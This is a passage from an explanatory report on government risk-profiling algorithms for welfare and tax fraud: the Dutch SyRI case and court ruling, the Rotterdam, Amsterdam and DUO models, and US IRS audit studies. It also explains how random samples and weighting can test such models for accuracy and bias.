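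2. The minister took advice from a steering group of the agencies that fight fraud, and announced the start in the government gazette.
3. The agencies sent their files to the Inlichtingenbureau, a foundation that handles data exchange for municipalities. It replaced names, addresses and citizen service numbers with codes and linked the files.
4. The software compared the coded records with the risk model. The bureau decoded only the records that pointed to an increased risk and sent them to the ministry. It then had four weeks to destroy its files.
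5. Analysts at the ministry's inspectorate looked for innocent explanations. If they found none, the ministry issued a risk report on the person. It had to destroy the data of everyone else within four weeks of the analysis.
6. The agencies compared the risk reports with up-to-date information and investigated if the suspicion still stood.

The people concerned usually did not know about this. The ministry kept each risk report in a register for two years but told people about a report only if they asked, according to The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the judgment that ended SyRI.

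The model gave points for each warning sign and flagged people whose total passed a cut-off. The Tweede Kamer's inquiry published the 2018 list of about fifty signs, each worth up to 20, 50 or 100 points. Situations that were less likely to have a lawful explanation earned more points. Receiving rent benefit for several addresses could bring 100 points. A single person on welfare who used less than 12 cubic metres of water a year could get 50, and someone who paid tax on three or more dogs could get 20.

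Some of the signs applied to people who claimed too little. Someone who had been on welfare for five years without applying for certain extra payments could get 100 points. Not asking for relief from local taxes could add 50, and not receiving healthcare allowance could add another 50. The officials' notes acknowledged that a person with the first sign might be living in severe poverty without using the help available. Someone who claimed none of the three could score 200, twice the maximum for claiming rent benefit at several addresses. Since SyRI looked for unlawful use of public money, finding that such a person was underpaid would presumably have counted as a false alarm.

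In early 2018 the inspectorate removed 36 signs, some because they were weak or unreliable. It also agreed with Toeslagen to add two signs based on that agency's risk scores for rent and childcare benefit. Any bias in the childcare model could then have carried over into SyRI.

### First the area, then the person

SyRI targeted in two stages, beginning with the choice of neighbourhood. Municipalities proposed the neighbourhoods, sometimes citing the number of people on benefits or fraud found there earlier, but they did not compare them with other areas. A former official told the Tweede Kamer's inquiry that such projects generally began with a welfare office's impression that many people in a neighbourhood were on benefits and that a good part of them were lax about the rules. The state confirmed in court that it had used SyRI only in "problem districts".

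Suppose a city makes 1,000 wrong payments, 150 of them in the chosen neighbourhood. The model scores 60 of those 150 above the cut-off, and the analysts send 45 of them to the agencies. Even if the agencies investigate every report perfectly, they find 45 errors, a detection share of 4.5%. Of the 955 they miss, 850 are outside the neighbourhood, 90 are below the cut-off and 15 were dropped by the analysts.

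The project would produce no evidence about the 850 or the 90, while the 45 confirmed cases would support the belief that the agencies had picked the right place. The groups that sued the state objected to this feedback loop and said it also stigmatised residents who never had a risk report.

The Hague District Court described the analysts' work as a human check for both false positives and false negatives. But the bureau sent them only the records the model had flagged. They could correct their own mistakes about those records but could not find people whom the model had scored too low.

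### What the agencies had to report back

The agencies had twenty months from the start of a project to report back to the minister. Under the decree in Staatsblad, they had to cover three things:

- the results of the risk reports, as far as these were available
- how usable the reports were
- the reasons, if a report had led to no further action

The minister then had to use this feedback to evaluate the risk model, and the inspectorate's analysts could adjust the model. All three items concern people whom SyRI had flagged, so the minister was evaluating the model on selective labels, which show false alarms but not missed errors.

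None of the decree's articles on SyRI required anyone to check an unflagged case, and the rules made such a check hard to carry out. The ministry could use SyRI data only to issue risk reports, which the law defined as findings of increased risk. Officials therefore could not randomly select low-scoring people and send their names to the agencies for comparison. An agency could still have sampled its own claims at random under its ordinary powers, but to compare the results with SyRI's scores, it would have needed data that the bureau had to destroy.

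The government defended this as a protection. The state secretary for social affairs explained in written answers to a member of parliament (Buitenweg and Van Ark, *Vragen van het lid Buitenweg (GroenLinks)*, 2018) that people without striking discrepancies in their data stayed unknown, so that agencies could not use investigative powers against them without a signal. This did protect people, but it also kept the ministry from learning how many errors SyRI missed.

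The ministry could not build up much evidence about flagged people either, because it had to destroy all of a project's data, including the feedback, within two years of the project's start. Unless officials kept anonymous totals, each evaluation could use data from only one project.

### Five projects and no confirmed cases

The best-documented project took place in Capelle aan den IJssel, near Rotterdam. SyRI produced risk reports on 137 people there, which led to a list of 41 addresses for the project team. According to later answers in Buitenweg and Van Ark's *Vragen van het lid Buitenweg (GroenLinks)* (2020), the team investigated none of these addresses, as far as the state secretary could establish.

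The official explanations for this differ. A draft of the project report said that most of the signals contained information that was out of date or that the agencies already had. In Buitenweg and Van Ark's *Vragen van het lid Buitenweg (GroenLinks)* (2019), the state secretary said in December 2019 that some data fields had been filled in wrongly, which spoiled the matching. Both explanations may be true. The final version of the report did not mention how many investigations SyRI had led to, and the ministry could not trace why the passage had changed. The figure of zero became public because the ministry had published the draft by mistake.

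Agencies in Capelle also selected 113 files on risky addresses together without SyRI, under a separate power to share data. Officials investigated these files and found no violation in 62 of them, which suggests a hit rate of about 45%. An article by the research group AlgorithmWatch prompted a question in parliament that treated the 113 files as SyRI reports, a mistake that Buitenweg and Van Ark corrected in 2018. The 45% is therefore not evidence about SyRI, and it isn't an error rate for the neighbourhood either, because the agencies picked the files for their risk.

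The other projects were in Eindhoven, Haarlem and two parts of Rotterdam. According to the Tweede Kamer's inquiry, none of the five led to signals worth investigating or to enforcement. Press reports from the time fit this. Computable's *Anti-fraudesysteem Syri schendt privacy* (2020) mentioned problems with the technology or with how the agencies carried out the projects. DutchNews.nl (2019) reported that Rotterdam's mayor had stopped a project in one neighbourhood because "it went too far", and that it was unclear whether SyRI had found any fraud in the other four areas.

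There are thus no confirmed cases on record. The hit rate is undefined rather than 0%, because the agencies in Capelle reviewed none of the 137 people. SyRI's designers had planned for feedback from flagged cases only, and in Capelle the only feedback they received was the reasons for taking no action.

### The judgment of 5 February 2020

A coalition of civil society groups sued the state in 2018, and the trade union federation FNV joined them. The Hague District Court ruled that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A government may interfere if the interference has a basis in law, pursues a legitimate aim and goes no further than is necessary in a democratic society. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and a pressing need, but held that the legislation failed the necessity test because it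 did not strike a fair balance between that aim and the intrusion.

The groups had also argued that SyRI had produced no results. The court rejected this argument because European case law did not require the state to show in advance that the system worked. The alleged lack of results was therefore not one of the court's reasons for ruling against SyRI.

The state argued that SyRI only compared existing facts using a simple decision tree, and that it did not use deep learning or predict who would commit an offence. It said the inspectorate had validated the model and the warning signs had worked in practice. It also said that analysts removed false alarms and that no agency could impose a sanction based on a risk report alone. The state would not disclose the model, arguing that people could then adapt their behaviour to it.

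This secrecy was a major reason the state lost its case. The judges could not check the state's description of SyRI because it had not given them the model, the warning signs or any other information they could verify. They assumed that the agencies were not using deep learning, but noted that the law would have allowed it. They also could not see how the inspectorate had done its validation. The subject of a risk report could hardly contest it without knowing how it was produced. The court also objected to the amount of data. The decree listed seventeen categories, and the judges found it hard to imagine any personal data that fell outside them. No independent body reviewed a project as a whole before it began.

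The court saw a risk that SyRI would make unintended links based on bias, for example against people with a low income or an immigration background. It could not tell whether the safeguards were enough to counter that risk, because it could not examine the model. It did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone, so its finding on discrimination was narrower than many summaries suggest.

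The ministry released documents on the risk models in June 2023, after a freedom of information request. Outsiders can now judge whether a warning sign seems reasonable, but the list of signs does not show how often each one was right. According to one note, nobody had tested the property value above which a single welfare recipient's home counted as suspicious.

### What the court left open

The court wanted a model that outsiders could verify, or other safeguards to make up for the secrecy, but it did not prescribe a method. It did not require agencies to select people at random or to check a random sample of unflagged cases. A random check would have given the state some of the evidence it lacked, but it would also have exposed people under no suspicion to investigation.

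The Hague District Court did not forbid risk profiles in general, and held that using SyRI only in problem districts was not necessarily disproportionate. It left undecided whether a risk report was an automated decision under European data protection law, but found that a report significantly affected a person's private life even if no investigation followed. This finding goes further than the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' later view that selection for an ordinary check normally has no such effect, though a SyRI report also stayed in a register that police and prosecutors could ask to use. The court refused to order the state to publish the model or to destroy all the data it had collected.

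### Data sharing after SyRI

The ruling removed the legal basis for SyRI but not for sharing data. Section 64 of the same act, which lets agencies exchange information to fight fraud, remained in force because the court did not consider it unlawful by itself. The agencies in Capelle had used this power to select their 113 files, so they could still pool data and target a neighbourhood without SyRI.

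The government meanwhile pursued a broader law on data processing by partnerships, the Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden. In *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights*, Appelman, Ó Fathaigh and van Hoboken (2021) called the legislation proposed after the ruling arguably more invasive than SyRI's. The government consulted the public on the detailed rules in early 2023, and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens advised on them at the end of that year. The advice led to technical changes and a few substantive ones, according to internetconsultatie.nl's *Consultatieverslag Besluit gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* (2024).

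The partnerships can include both public and private organisations. The draft rules discussed in the government gazette, Staatscourant (2024), would give each partnership or cluster of partnerships an advisory committee. Its members come from the participating organisations, although private participants need not appoint anyone. The Hague court criticised a similar arrangement under SyRI, where the steering group that advised the minister consisted of bodies with their own interest in fighting fraud.

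## Using a random sample to test a risk model for accuracy and discrimination

In defending SyRI, the Dutch state said it had validated the risk model but gave the judges no figures to check. An agency can produce such figures by reviewing a random sample of cases as well as the flagged ones. The hit rate among flagged cases divided by the error rate in the random sample is the model's lift, or how many times better than chance the model is at finding errors.

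Two Dutch programmes had similar hit rates but very different lift. DUO, the student finance agency, checked whether students who received a higher grant for living away from their parents actually lived elsewhere. Rotterdam used a model to choose welfare recipients for investigation.

| | DUO, 2014 | Rotterdam's welfare model |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate among selected cases | 38.9% | about 32% |
| Error rate in a random sample | 3.6% | about 21% |
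| Lift | 10.8 | 1.5 |

The DUO figures come from *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), a study DUO commissioned from Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit. The Rotterdam figures come from Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism group that obtained the city's internal evaluations. The city had found its model 50% better than random selection, which would mean a hit rate of about 32%. On hit rates alone, the two programmes would seem about equally good at finding errors.

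A random sample can also be used to estimate the detection share. In February 2014, 248,650 students received DUO's higher grant. If 3.6% of them were not entitled to it, as in the random sample, about 9,000 students were misusing the grant. DUO's checks found 1,240 of them, or 14%, according to Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024). The addendum covers students who had the grant on 1 February, for whom the hit rate was 44%. Because the random sample contained only 387 students, 14 of them with misuse, the detection share could be between about 8% and 23%. DUO selected students far better than chance but still missed most of the misuse, mainly because it visited only 2,810 students.

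Lift is meaningful only if officials review both sets of cases equally thoroughly. If they visit flagged people at home but send the others a letter, they will find more errors in the flagged group even if the model is useless. DUO's figure also depends on which students officials chose from the list its risk profile produced, so it does not show how well the profile worked alone.

### Rotterdam's welfare model

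From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine learning model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by risk. Each year the city investigated about 1,000 of those with the highest scores. Some had to hand over bank statements, and others had home visits in which investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes. The consultancy Accenture helped build the model, which combined 500 decision trees and used 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, language skills and caseworkers' comments on physical appearance.

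Rotterdam was the only one of dozens of cities willing to share its code, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023). The city also released the model, but sent charts instead of the training data. The journalists discovered that the file with the charts also contained the data.

The training data covered people the city had already investigated. The city had chosen some at random, some after anonymous tips, and some for themed investigations, for example of all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. It told Lighthouse Reports that it had also added the results for people selected by the model, which it retrained every year. Rotterdam therefore had the same kind of feedback loop as Toeslagen, although the random cases should have weakened it.

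About half the people in the training data had broken a rule, deliberately or not, compared with 21% in the random sample. Lighthouse Reports points out that mixing cases from different sources can mislead a model even if every investigation is fair. Suppose that investigators find violations in 50% of cases from tips and 20% of cases from themed investigations. If 80% of the women in the data come from tips but only 20% of the men, the data would show violations by 44% of the women and 26% of the men. The model would learn that women are riskier, although the whole difference comes from how the city selected people for investigation.

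The data included only 52 people under 27. That age group made up about 7% of welfare recipients, so a representative set of this size would have included about 880. Yet age affected the score more than any other characteristic. When the journalists changed only people's ages, the average score ranged from 0.45 to 0.56, with the young scoring highest.

The journalists tested other characteristics in the same way, using copies of the data that differed in one respect. The model flagged 2.2 times as many people when every record showed poor Dutch as when every record showed good Dutch. It flagged women 1.25 times as often as men with otherwise identical records. Having a child made little difference by itself, but parents in the real data were overrepresented among the high scores by a factor of 1.7 because of other circumstances that go with parenthood. When every record described a migrant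 mother, the model flagged more than five times as many people as when every record described a single Dutch man. Some of these artificial records combine characteristics that seldom occur together, so the exact ratios are less reliable than their direction.

The tests show what raised a score, but the journalists could not tell whether the higher scores were justified, because the city had not given them the results of the investigations or told them which people it had chosen at random. The city had this information and could have used the random sample to check whether equal shares of women and men with the same score had broken a rule.

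Rotterdam's code included a simpler test for whether certain groups were overrepresented among the highest scores, but the city confirmed that it had not used the test. The city also said it had suspended the model after similar internal checks found bias that it could not remove. France's social security agency, CNAF, had never audited its model for bias when the journalists asked, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

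With a lift of 1.5, Rotterdam's model would find about 105 more violations in 1,000 investigations than random selection would. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the model's performance figures for the journalists, called it "essentially random guessing", which is a little harsh. But the gain is small for a system that needs so much personal information and flags some groups far more often than others.

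### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam wanted to avoid such failures when it began designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019. Caseworkers in the city read each new welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators. Smart Check was meant to take over this first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer applicants, find problems in a larger share of its investigations, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

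The model used 15 characteristics, such as earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file, and left out gender, nationality and age. It was a type of model whose scores people can trace back to each characteristic. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

Amsterdam trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Over half the cases in the training data were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that the labels depended partly on the judgement of whoever assigned them.

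Before using the model on real decisions, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The city calculated the share of all applicants in each group whom the model had wrongly flagged. This share was 30% higher for people without Dutch nationality than for Dutch nationals, and almost twice as high for people with a non-Western nationality as for those with a Western one.

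The city also tested its caseworkers, which governments rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often than other applicants.

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose applications had warranted investigation and more to those whose applications had not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. On the test data, this nearly eliminated the difference between the two groups. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

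In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 incoming applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. It now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The project's manager had wanted another 12 months to improve the model, but the city could not rule out that the model discriminated. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

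Lighthouse Reports thinks the model flagged too many people because the threshold was too low. Cases that warranted investigation were much more common in the training data than among real applicants, so the scores were probably too high. A random sample of new applications could have helped the city set a better threshold before the pilot.

The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may be due to chance. If the model wrongly flagged 120 of 800 men, a 22% higher rate for women would be about 146 of 800, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The correction may also have shifted the problem to other groups. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that the correction might reduce bias against migrants overall but still leave migrant women worse off. The journalists found that the gap between full-time parents and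 other applicants grew after the correction.

Accounts of the pilot differ on its comparison group. Lighthouse Reports' technical account states that the model fully replaced the caseworkers, so the city could compare it only with earlier results. The article that the Pulitzer Center published describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model. Neither describes a random check of applications that both the model and the caseworkers classed as safe.

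When Amsterdam abandoned the model, it went back to the caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased. The city had promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but by mid-2025 had postponed it several times.

### The outcome test

Amsterdam judged fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. Another method, the outcome test, compares hit rates between groups. If an agency needs less evidence to investigate one group, it will investigate more weak cases from that group and find fewer errors per investigation. A lower hit rate therefore suggests bias against the group. Economists use the test to look for discrimination in police searches and lending.

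The outcome test and Amsterdam's measure gave opposite answers for the original Smart Check model:

| | Dutch nationals | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Hit rate | 60.4% | 66.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not warrant investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model was slightly biased against Dutch nationals by the outcome test, because its flags were less often right for them, but it was biased against everyone else by the last two measures.

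If a model finds the same share of errors in two groups and has the same hit rate in both, it wrongly flags a larger share of correct applications in the group where errors are more common. Suppose a share p of a group's applications contain errors, the model flags a share d of those, and its hit rate, the share of flagged applications that contain errors, is h. It then wrongly flags p × d × (1 − h)/h of the group's applications. Dividing this by 1 − p gives the share of correct applications that are wrongly flagged, which rises with p if d and h stay the same. A city therefore can't equalise d, h and this share across groups unless the groups have the same error rate or the model makes no false alarms.

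Amsterdam's figures imply that 47% of the Dutch nationals in its data and 60% of the others warranted investigation. Caseworkers normally flagged only 7% of applicants, so the people in the data can't have been typical. The city would have needed a random sample to find out whether the groups' true error rates differed.

The outcome test can also be wrong about how an agency treats people. In this invented example, an agency reviews 200 claims from each of three groups and knows the exact risk of error in each claim.

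| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed claims with an 80% risk | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| Reviewed claims with a 30% risk | 100 | 180 | 30 |
| Reviewed claims with a 10% risk | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Errors found | 110 | 70 | 110 |
| Hit rate | 55% | 35% | 55% |

The agency applies the same rule to groups A and B, reviewing every claim with a risk of at least 30%. Group B's hit rate is lower only because fewer of its claims have a very high risk, but the outcome test would suggest that the agency discriminates against group B. In group C, the agency also reviews claims with a 10% risk, which it would not review in the other groups. This is discrimination, but the test does not detect it because group C has so many high-risk claims that its hit rate is the same as group A's.

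If the agency knew each claim's exact risk, it could solve the problem by comparing only the lowest-risk claims it reviewed in each group. Their hit rate is 30% in groups A and B and 10% in group C. A real agency has only the model's scores, and a score of 0.3 might correspond to a 30% error rate in one group and 15% in another. A random sample from each group shows the actual error rate at each score. It also lets researchers test whether people who made equally large errors were equally likely to be checked.

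### Race in US tax audits

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) used the random audits of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to study this question in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*. They had data on about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and some 780,000 ordinary audits. They first needed to know the race of the people audited, which the IRS does not record, so they estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from the person's first name, surname and neighbourhood.

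They then calculated the racial gap in audit rates in two ways. One method splits each return between the groups, so that a taxpayer with a 70% probability of being Black counts as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one. This underestimates the gap if, among people with the same estimated probability, the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often. The other fits a straight line to audit rates against the probability of being Black, and takes the difference between the line's values at 0% and 100%. This overestimates the gap if names and neighbourhoods are also linked to audits for other reasons, such as low income. If both conditions hold, the true gap lies between the two results. To check this, the researchers matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to voter records from North Carolina, where many voters had stated their race.

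The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The difference was between 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points, when the audit rate for the whole population was 0.54%.

Much of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment for workers on low and middle incomes. Black taxpayers are more likely to claim it, and the IRS audits its claimants more than most people. But among claimants, the audit rate for Black taxpayers was still 2.9 to 4.4 times as high as for other claimants. A computer chose most of these audits without data on anyone's race, so deliberate discrimination was an unlikely cause.

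Because of selective labels, the researchers could not use ordinary audits to explain the gap. The IRS also conducts most of these audits by post and generally disallows a claim if the taxpayer does not reply. An adjustment may therefore reflect a missing reply rather than a proven error, as with Toeslagen's unanswered letters. The researchers instead used 71,878 random audits from the IRS's National Research Program for the years 2010 to 2014.

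With these data, the researchers sorted claimants into ten groups by the total amount of tax they had underreported. In every group, the IRS audited Black claimants at a higher rate, so differences in that amount did not explain the gap.

The researchers also simulated other ways of selecting audits. They knew what each simulated audit would have found because auditors had already examined every return in the random sample. When the goal was to find overclaimed tax credits, which is the published goal of the IRS's main programme for these claimants, a model selected Black claimants more often than others. It selected them less often when the goal was to find the largest total amount of underreported tax.

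The difference arises because Black and non-Black claimants tend to make different kinds of errors. The claimants who underreport most are disproportionately non-Black, and they tend to have large business incomes and hide so much of that income that they seem to qualify for the credit. Most of what they owe is ordinary tax, so a model designed to find only overclaimed credits gives them a low priority. Black claimants more often appeared to break the rules about which children a taxpayer may claim, which directly affects the credit.

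So even a model that accurately predicts overclaimed credits could produce a large racial gap. Testing its hit rate against a random sample would not reveal the problem if only overclaimed credits counted as errors. The agency also has to consider whether it is looking for the right errors. Changing the goal would be more expensive, because auditing business income costs more than sending letters asking for proof that a child lives with the taxpayer. But the IRS would detect more unpaid tax with the same number of audits.

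The goal explained only part of the gap, which was larger than differences in overclaimed credits would imply. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that some information the IRS uses, such as child custody records, may predict errors less well for some groups. They call this evidence suggestive because the agency's model is confidential.

### Income in US tax audits

Using the same random audits, Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) found in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* that the share of taxpayers who underreport by more than $200 rises with income, and that the richest tenth underreport the largest amounts. Yet in 2014 the IRS audited the lowest earners at a higher rate than any other group except those earning nearly $1 million.

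The researchers trained several models on the random audits and used each to select 0.644% of taxpayers, the average audit rate at the time. When the models predicted only whether someone had underreported by more than $200, the more flexible and accurate ones selected fewer high earners and more middle earners. The researchers had expected that more accurate models might select more high earners.

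When the models predicted how much extra tax was owed instead of whether there was an error, audits shifted strongly towards high earners and brought in more money. Suppose one taxpayer has a 90% chance of owing an extra $300 and another has a 40% chance of owing an extra $20,000. A model that predicts whether there is an error picks the first, while one that predicts the amount picks the second, whose expected debt is $8,000, compared with $270 for the first. Standard techniques for making error rates equal across income groups reduced some of the disparities but also greatly reduced revenue.

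Costs can reverse this result because the IRS audits people on low incomes mostly by post, which is cheap. When the researchers maximised the money recovered per dollar spent, nearly all the audits went to lower earners, even with a model that predicted amounts.

Black and colleagues cite earlier research that found the random audits miss some evasion by high earners. The mismatch between who underreports and who gets audited is therefore probably larger than they estimate.

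### DUO's home visits

DUO's random samples were much smaller. From 2012 to 2023 the agency scored students on their type of education, their age and the distance between their address and their parents' home. Officials then chose from the resulting list whom to check, usually with a home visit. In June 2023 Dutch journalists reported that 367 of 376 students whom lawyers had defended in such cases had a migration background. That figure covered only students who had found a lawyer, and DUO had no data on students' backgrounds to check it against.

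Statistics Netherlands later supplied totals for each group. In Algorithm Audit's addendum, a student counted as having a non-European migration background if the student or a parent was born outside Europe.

| Stage, 2014 | Students | Share with a non-European migration background |
|---|---|---|
| Received the grant | 248,650 | 22.0% |
| High risk according to the profile | 42,800 | 36.0% |
| Selected for a check | 2,810 | 63.2% |
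| DUO recorded misuse | 1,240 | 86.3% |

The officials' selection increased the disparity more than the profile did. Among students whom the profile rated high-risk, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to face a check as those of Dutch origin. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, but did not investigate the cause. Work instructions may have contributed, since they excluded student houses from visits and directed attention to students living with relatives or close to their parents. Distance from parents therefore affected both the risk score and the officials' selection. Students living at no distance from their parents had risk scores 3.7 times the average, but were 8.3 times as likely as average to be visited.

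A student with a non-European background was three times as likely as one of Dutch origin to get a visit that found no misuse. Yet the outcome test, taken at face value, suggests that DUO was biased against students without a non-European background, because it checked them on weaker evidence. The addendum's figures imply a hit rate of about 17% for these students and 60% for those with a non-European background.

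The gap in hit rates has several possible explanations. Misuse may have been more common among students with a non-European background. Officials may have had better clues for the living arrangements they associated with these students. Or inspectors may have been quicker to conclude that these students were breaking the rules, which Algorithm Audit could not examine.

DUO's random samples were too small to settle the question. The agency drew 387 students in 2014 and 293 in 2017, and found that 3.6% and 3.8% of them had misused the grant. If the 2014 sample matched the population, it included about 85 students with a non-European background. At the average rate, only about three of them would have misused the grant.

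To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between misuse rates of 6% and 3%, DUO would have needed about 750 randomly chosen students from each group. That is 1,500 checks, just over half the number it carried out in 2014. It could have done these checks in a single year, but it would have needed either help from Statistics Netherlands to draw the sample or a uniform sample of about 2,600 students.

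The samples did allow Algorithm Audit to test the profile's criteria. Age had no significant link with misuse in either sample, and type of education was significantly linked only in the 2014 sample. Some distance categories predicted misuse, including addresses within a kilometre of the parents' home. One sample contained about 14 cases of misuse and the other 11, so real links could easily have gone unnoticed, and the results do not prove that age and education were irrelevant. But DUO had used both criteria for over a decade without adequate evidence to support them.

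*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) later analysed data on 298,882 students from 2014 and 2019 with a tool that looks for bias without information on protected characteristics. Such a tool can help an agency find groups to examine more closely, but it can't replace a larger random sample because it doesn't measure how common misuse is in each group.

The government apologised for indirect discrimination in March 2024. Computable reported that the Dutch data protection authority also found the profile discriminatory and unlawful because its criteria had no objective justification. In September 2025 DUO began revising old decisions and repaying students, according to its *Stand van de uitvoering OCW 2026* (2026).

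DUO can now collect the evidence it lacked. In June 2023 the education minister told it to select students only at random until further notice, according to the minister's answers to the Tweede Kamer. A later letter to the Tweede Kamer confirmed that DUO was doing so. In April 2026 the education ministry (Ministerie van OCW, 2026) reported that it was working with DUO on a new checking process.

That month, *Motie van het lid Ergin* (Ergin, 2026) called for an outside test of the new approach for bias before DUO introduces it. The minister has promised an independent review, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*, although a state commission wants the government to stop such profiling altogether. If DUO has kept the results of its random checks, the reviewers could use them to test the new process on students whom no profile had selected.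 At the rates in DUO's earlier samples, though, 1,000 random checks would find fewer than 40 cases of misuse, compared with almost 390 under the old selection.

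## Combining random and targeted review

An agency can split its budget between random and targeted review. It then corrects nearly as many errors as it would by targeting alone, and can estimate how many it missed.

### One budget, two samples

The agency in the earlier example issues 100,000 decisions and can review 2,000. This time, officials review the 1,600 decisions with the highest risk scores and find 1,000 errors. They also review a random sample of 400 of the remaining 98,400 decisions and find 21 errors.

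Inverse probability weighting combines the two results. Officials reviewed every high-scoring decision, so each of those counts once. Each of the others had a 1 in 246 chance of selection, so each of the 400 random cases counts 246 times. The estimate is 1,000 + 21 × 246, or about 6,170 errors.

All the uncertainty comes from the random part. Its error rate is 5.25%, plus or minus 2.2 percentage points, a margin of about 2,150 errors among 98,400 decisions. The 95% range for the total is roughly 4,000 to 8,300 errors. These figures fit world B, where the true total was 6,100. In world A, reviewers would have found about 5 errors in the same 400 reviews, giving an estimated total of about 2,200.

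Without the weights, the agency would divide 1,021 errors by 2,000 reviews and get an error rate of 51%. The weighted rate is about 6%.

The agency corrects 1,021 wrong decisions, compared with 1,200 if it targeted all 2,000 reviews. The table shows other ways to split the budget, assuming that half the decisions ranked between 1,601 and 2,000 are wrong.

| Targeted reviews | Random reviews | Errors corrected | 95% margin on the total number of errors |
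|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0 | 1,200 | cannot be calculated |
| 1,900 | 100 | 1,155 | ±4,200 |
| 1,800 | 200 | 1,110 | ±3,000 |
| 1,600 | 400 | 1,021 | ±2,150 |
| 0 | 2,000 | 122 | ±1,050 |

Increasing the number of random reviews from 100 to 400 halves the margin of error but results in 134 fewer corrections. Halving the margin again requires making all 2,000 reviews random, which reduces corrections by about another 900.

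The agency may also recover the 179 corrections it loses by selecting 400 reviews at random. In world B, about 6 of the 21 errors in the random sample would come from double-counted holiday pay, and an agency that recognised the cause could correct all 1,500 decisions with that error.

### Using the scores to draw the random cases

Risk scores can also improve the random sample. Suppose 8,400 of the 98,400 decisions have medium scores and a 30% error rate, while the other 90,000 have low scores and an error rate of about 2.9%. The agency can draw a separate random sample from each group.

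| Middling-score reviews | Low-score reviews | Weights | Errors found | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample of 400 from both groups | | 246 | 21 | ±2,150 |
| 80 | 320 | 105 and 281 | 33 | ±1,850 |
| 300 | 100 | 28 and 900 | 93 | ±3,000 |

Assigning 80 reviews to the middling group and 320 to the low-scoring group is close to the most precise split possible. It follows Neyman allocation, which assigns reviews to each group in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its outcomes, √(p(1 − p)). Outcomes vary more in the middling group, but the low-scoring group is so much larger that it should get four times as many reviews.

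The split of 300 and 100 will appeal to an agency that wants to correct more errors, because it finds 93. But only about 3 of those are in the low-scoring group, where each error counts 900 times, so finding one more or one fewer there would change the estimate by 900.

Agencies can limit this problem by setting a minimum chance of selection for every case. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) builds such a minimum into an algorithm for checking AI decisions. For each case, the algorithm picks one of several thresholds at random and sends the case to an auditor if its score is below it. With a small fixed probability, it sets the threshold to infinity, so the auditor gets the case whatever its score. If an agency set this probability at 1 in 500, no case would count more than 500 times.

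### Why selected cases mislead

The 51% error rate would not improve with more reviews. In March 2026, Ao, Chen and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*. They consider a manager who wants to find the best of several customer service systems. A language model scores every conversation cheaply but with unknown biases, and the manager can pay for human audits of some conversations.

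Ao and colleagues prove that if the manager uses only the language model's scores, there are always two possible situations that produce identical scores but have different best systems. In at least one of them, the manager chooses wrongly at least half the time. Human audits can solve this, but they also show that if the manager picks conversations to audit by their scores and simply averages the results, the average can settle on a wrong value even as the number of audits grows without limit.

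Their remedy starts with the average score of all conversations, audited or not, and adds the average gap between the human result and the score, weighting each audited conversation's gap by one divided by its chance of being audited. An agency could do the same with risk scores. Suppose the 98,400 unflagged decisions have an average score of 3%, but the 400 in the random sample happen to average 4%. Reviewers find errors in 5.25% of the sample, which is 1.25 points above its average score. The agency adds this gap to 3% and estimates an error rate of 4.25%. This is lower than the sample's error rate because the sample happened to contain slightly too many risky cases. The estimate is right on average even if the scores are biased.

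Weighting corrects for how cases were selected only if the agency knows each case's chance of selection and that chance is never zero. Selection also must not depend on any information about the true outcome that the agency has not recorded. If an official skips a selected case because the claimant seems honest, and does not record this, the weights no longer correct for the selection.

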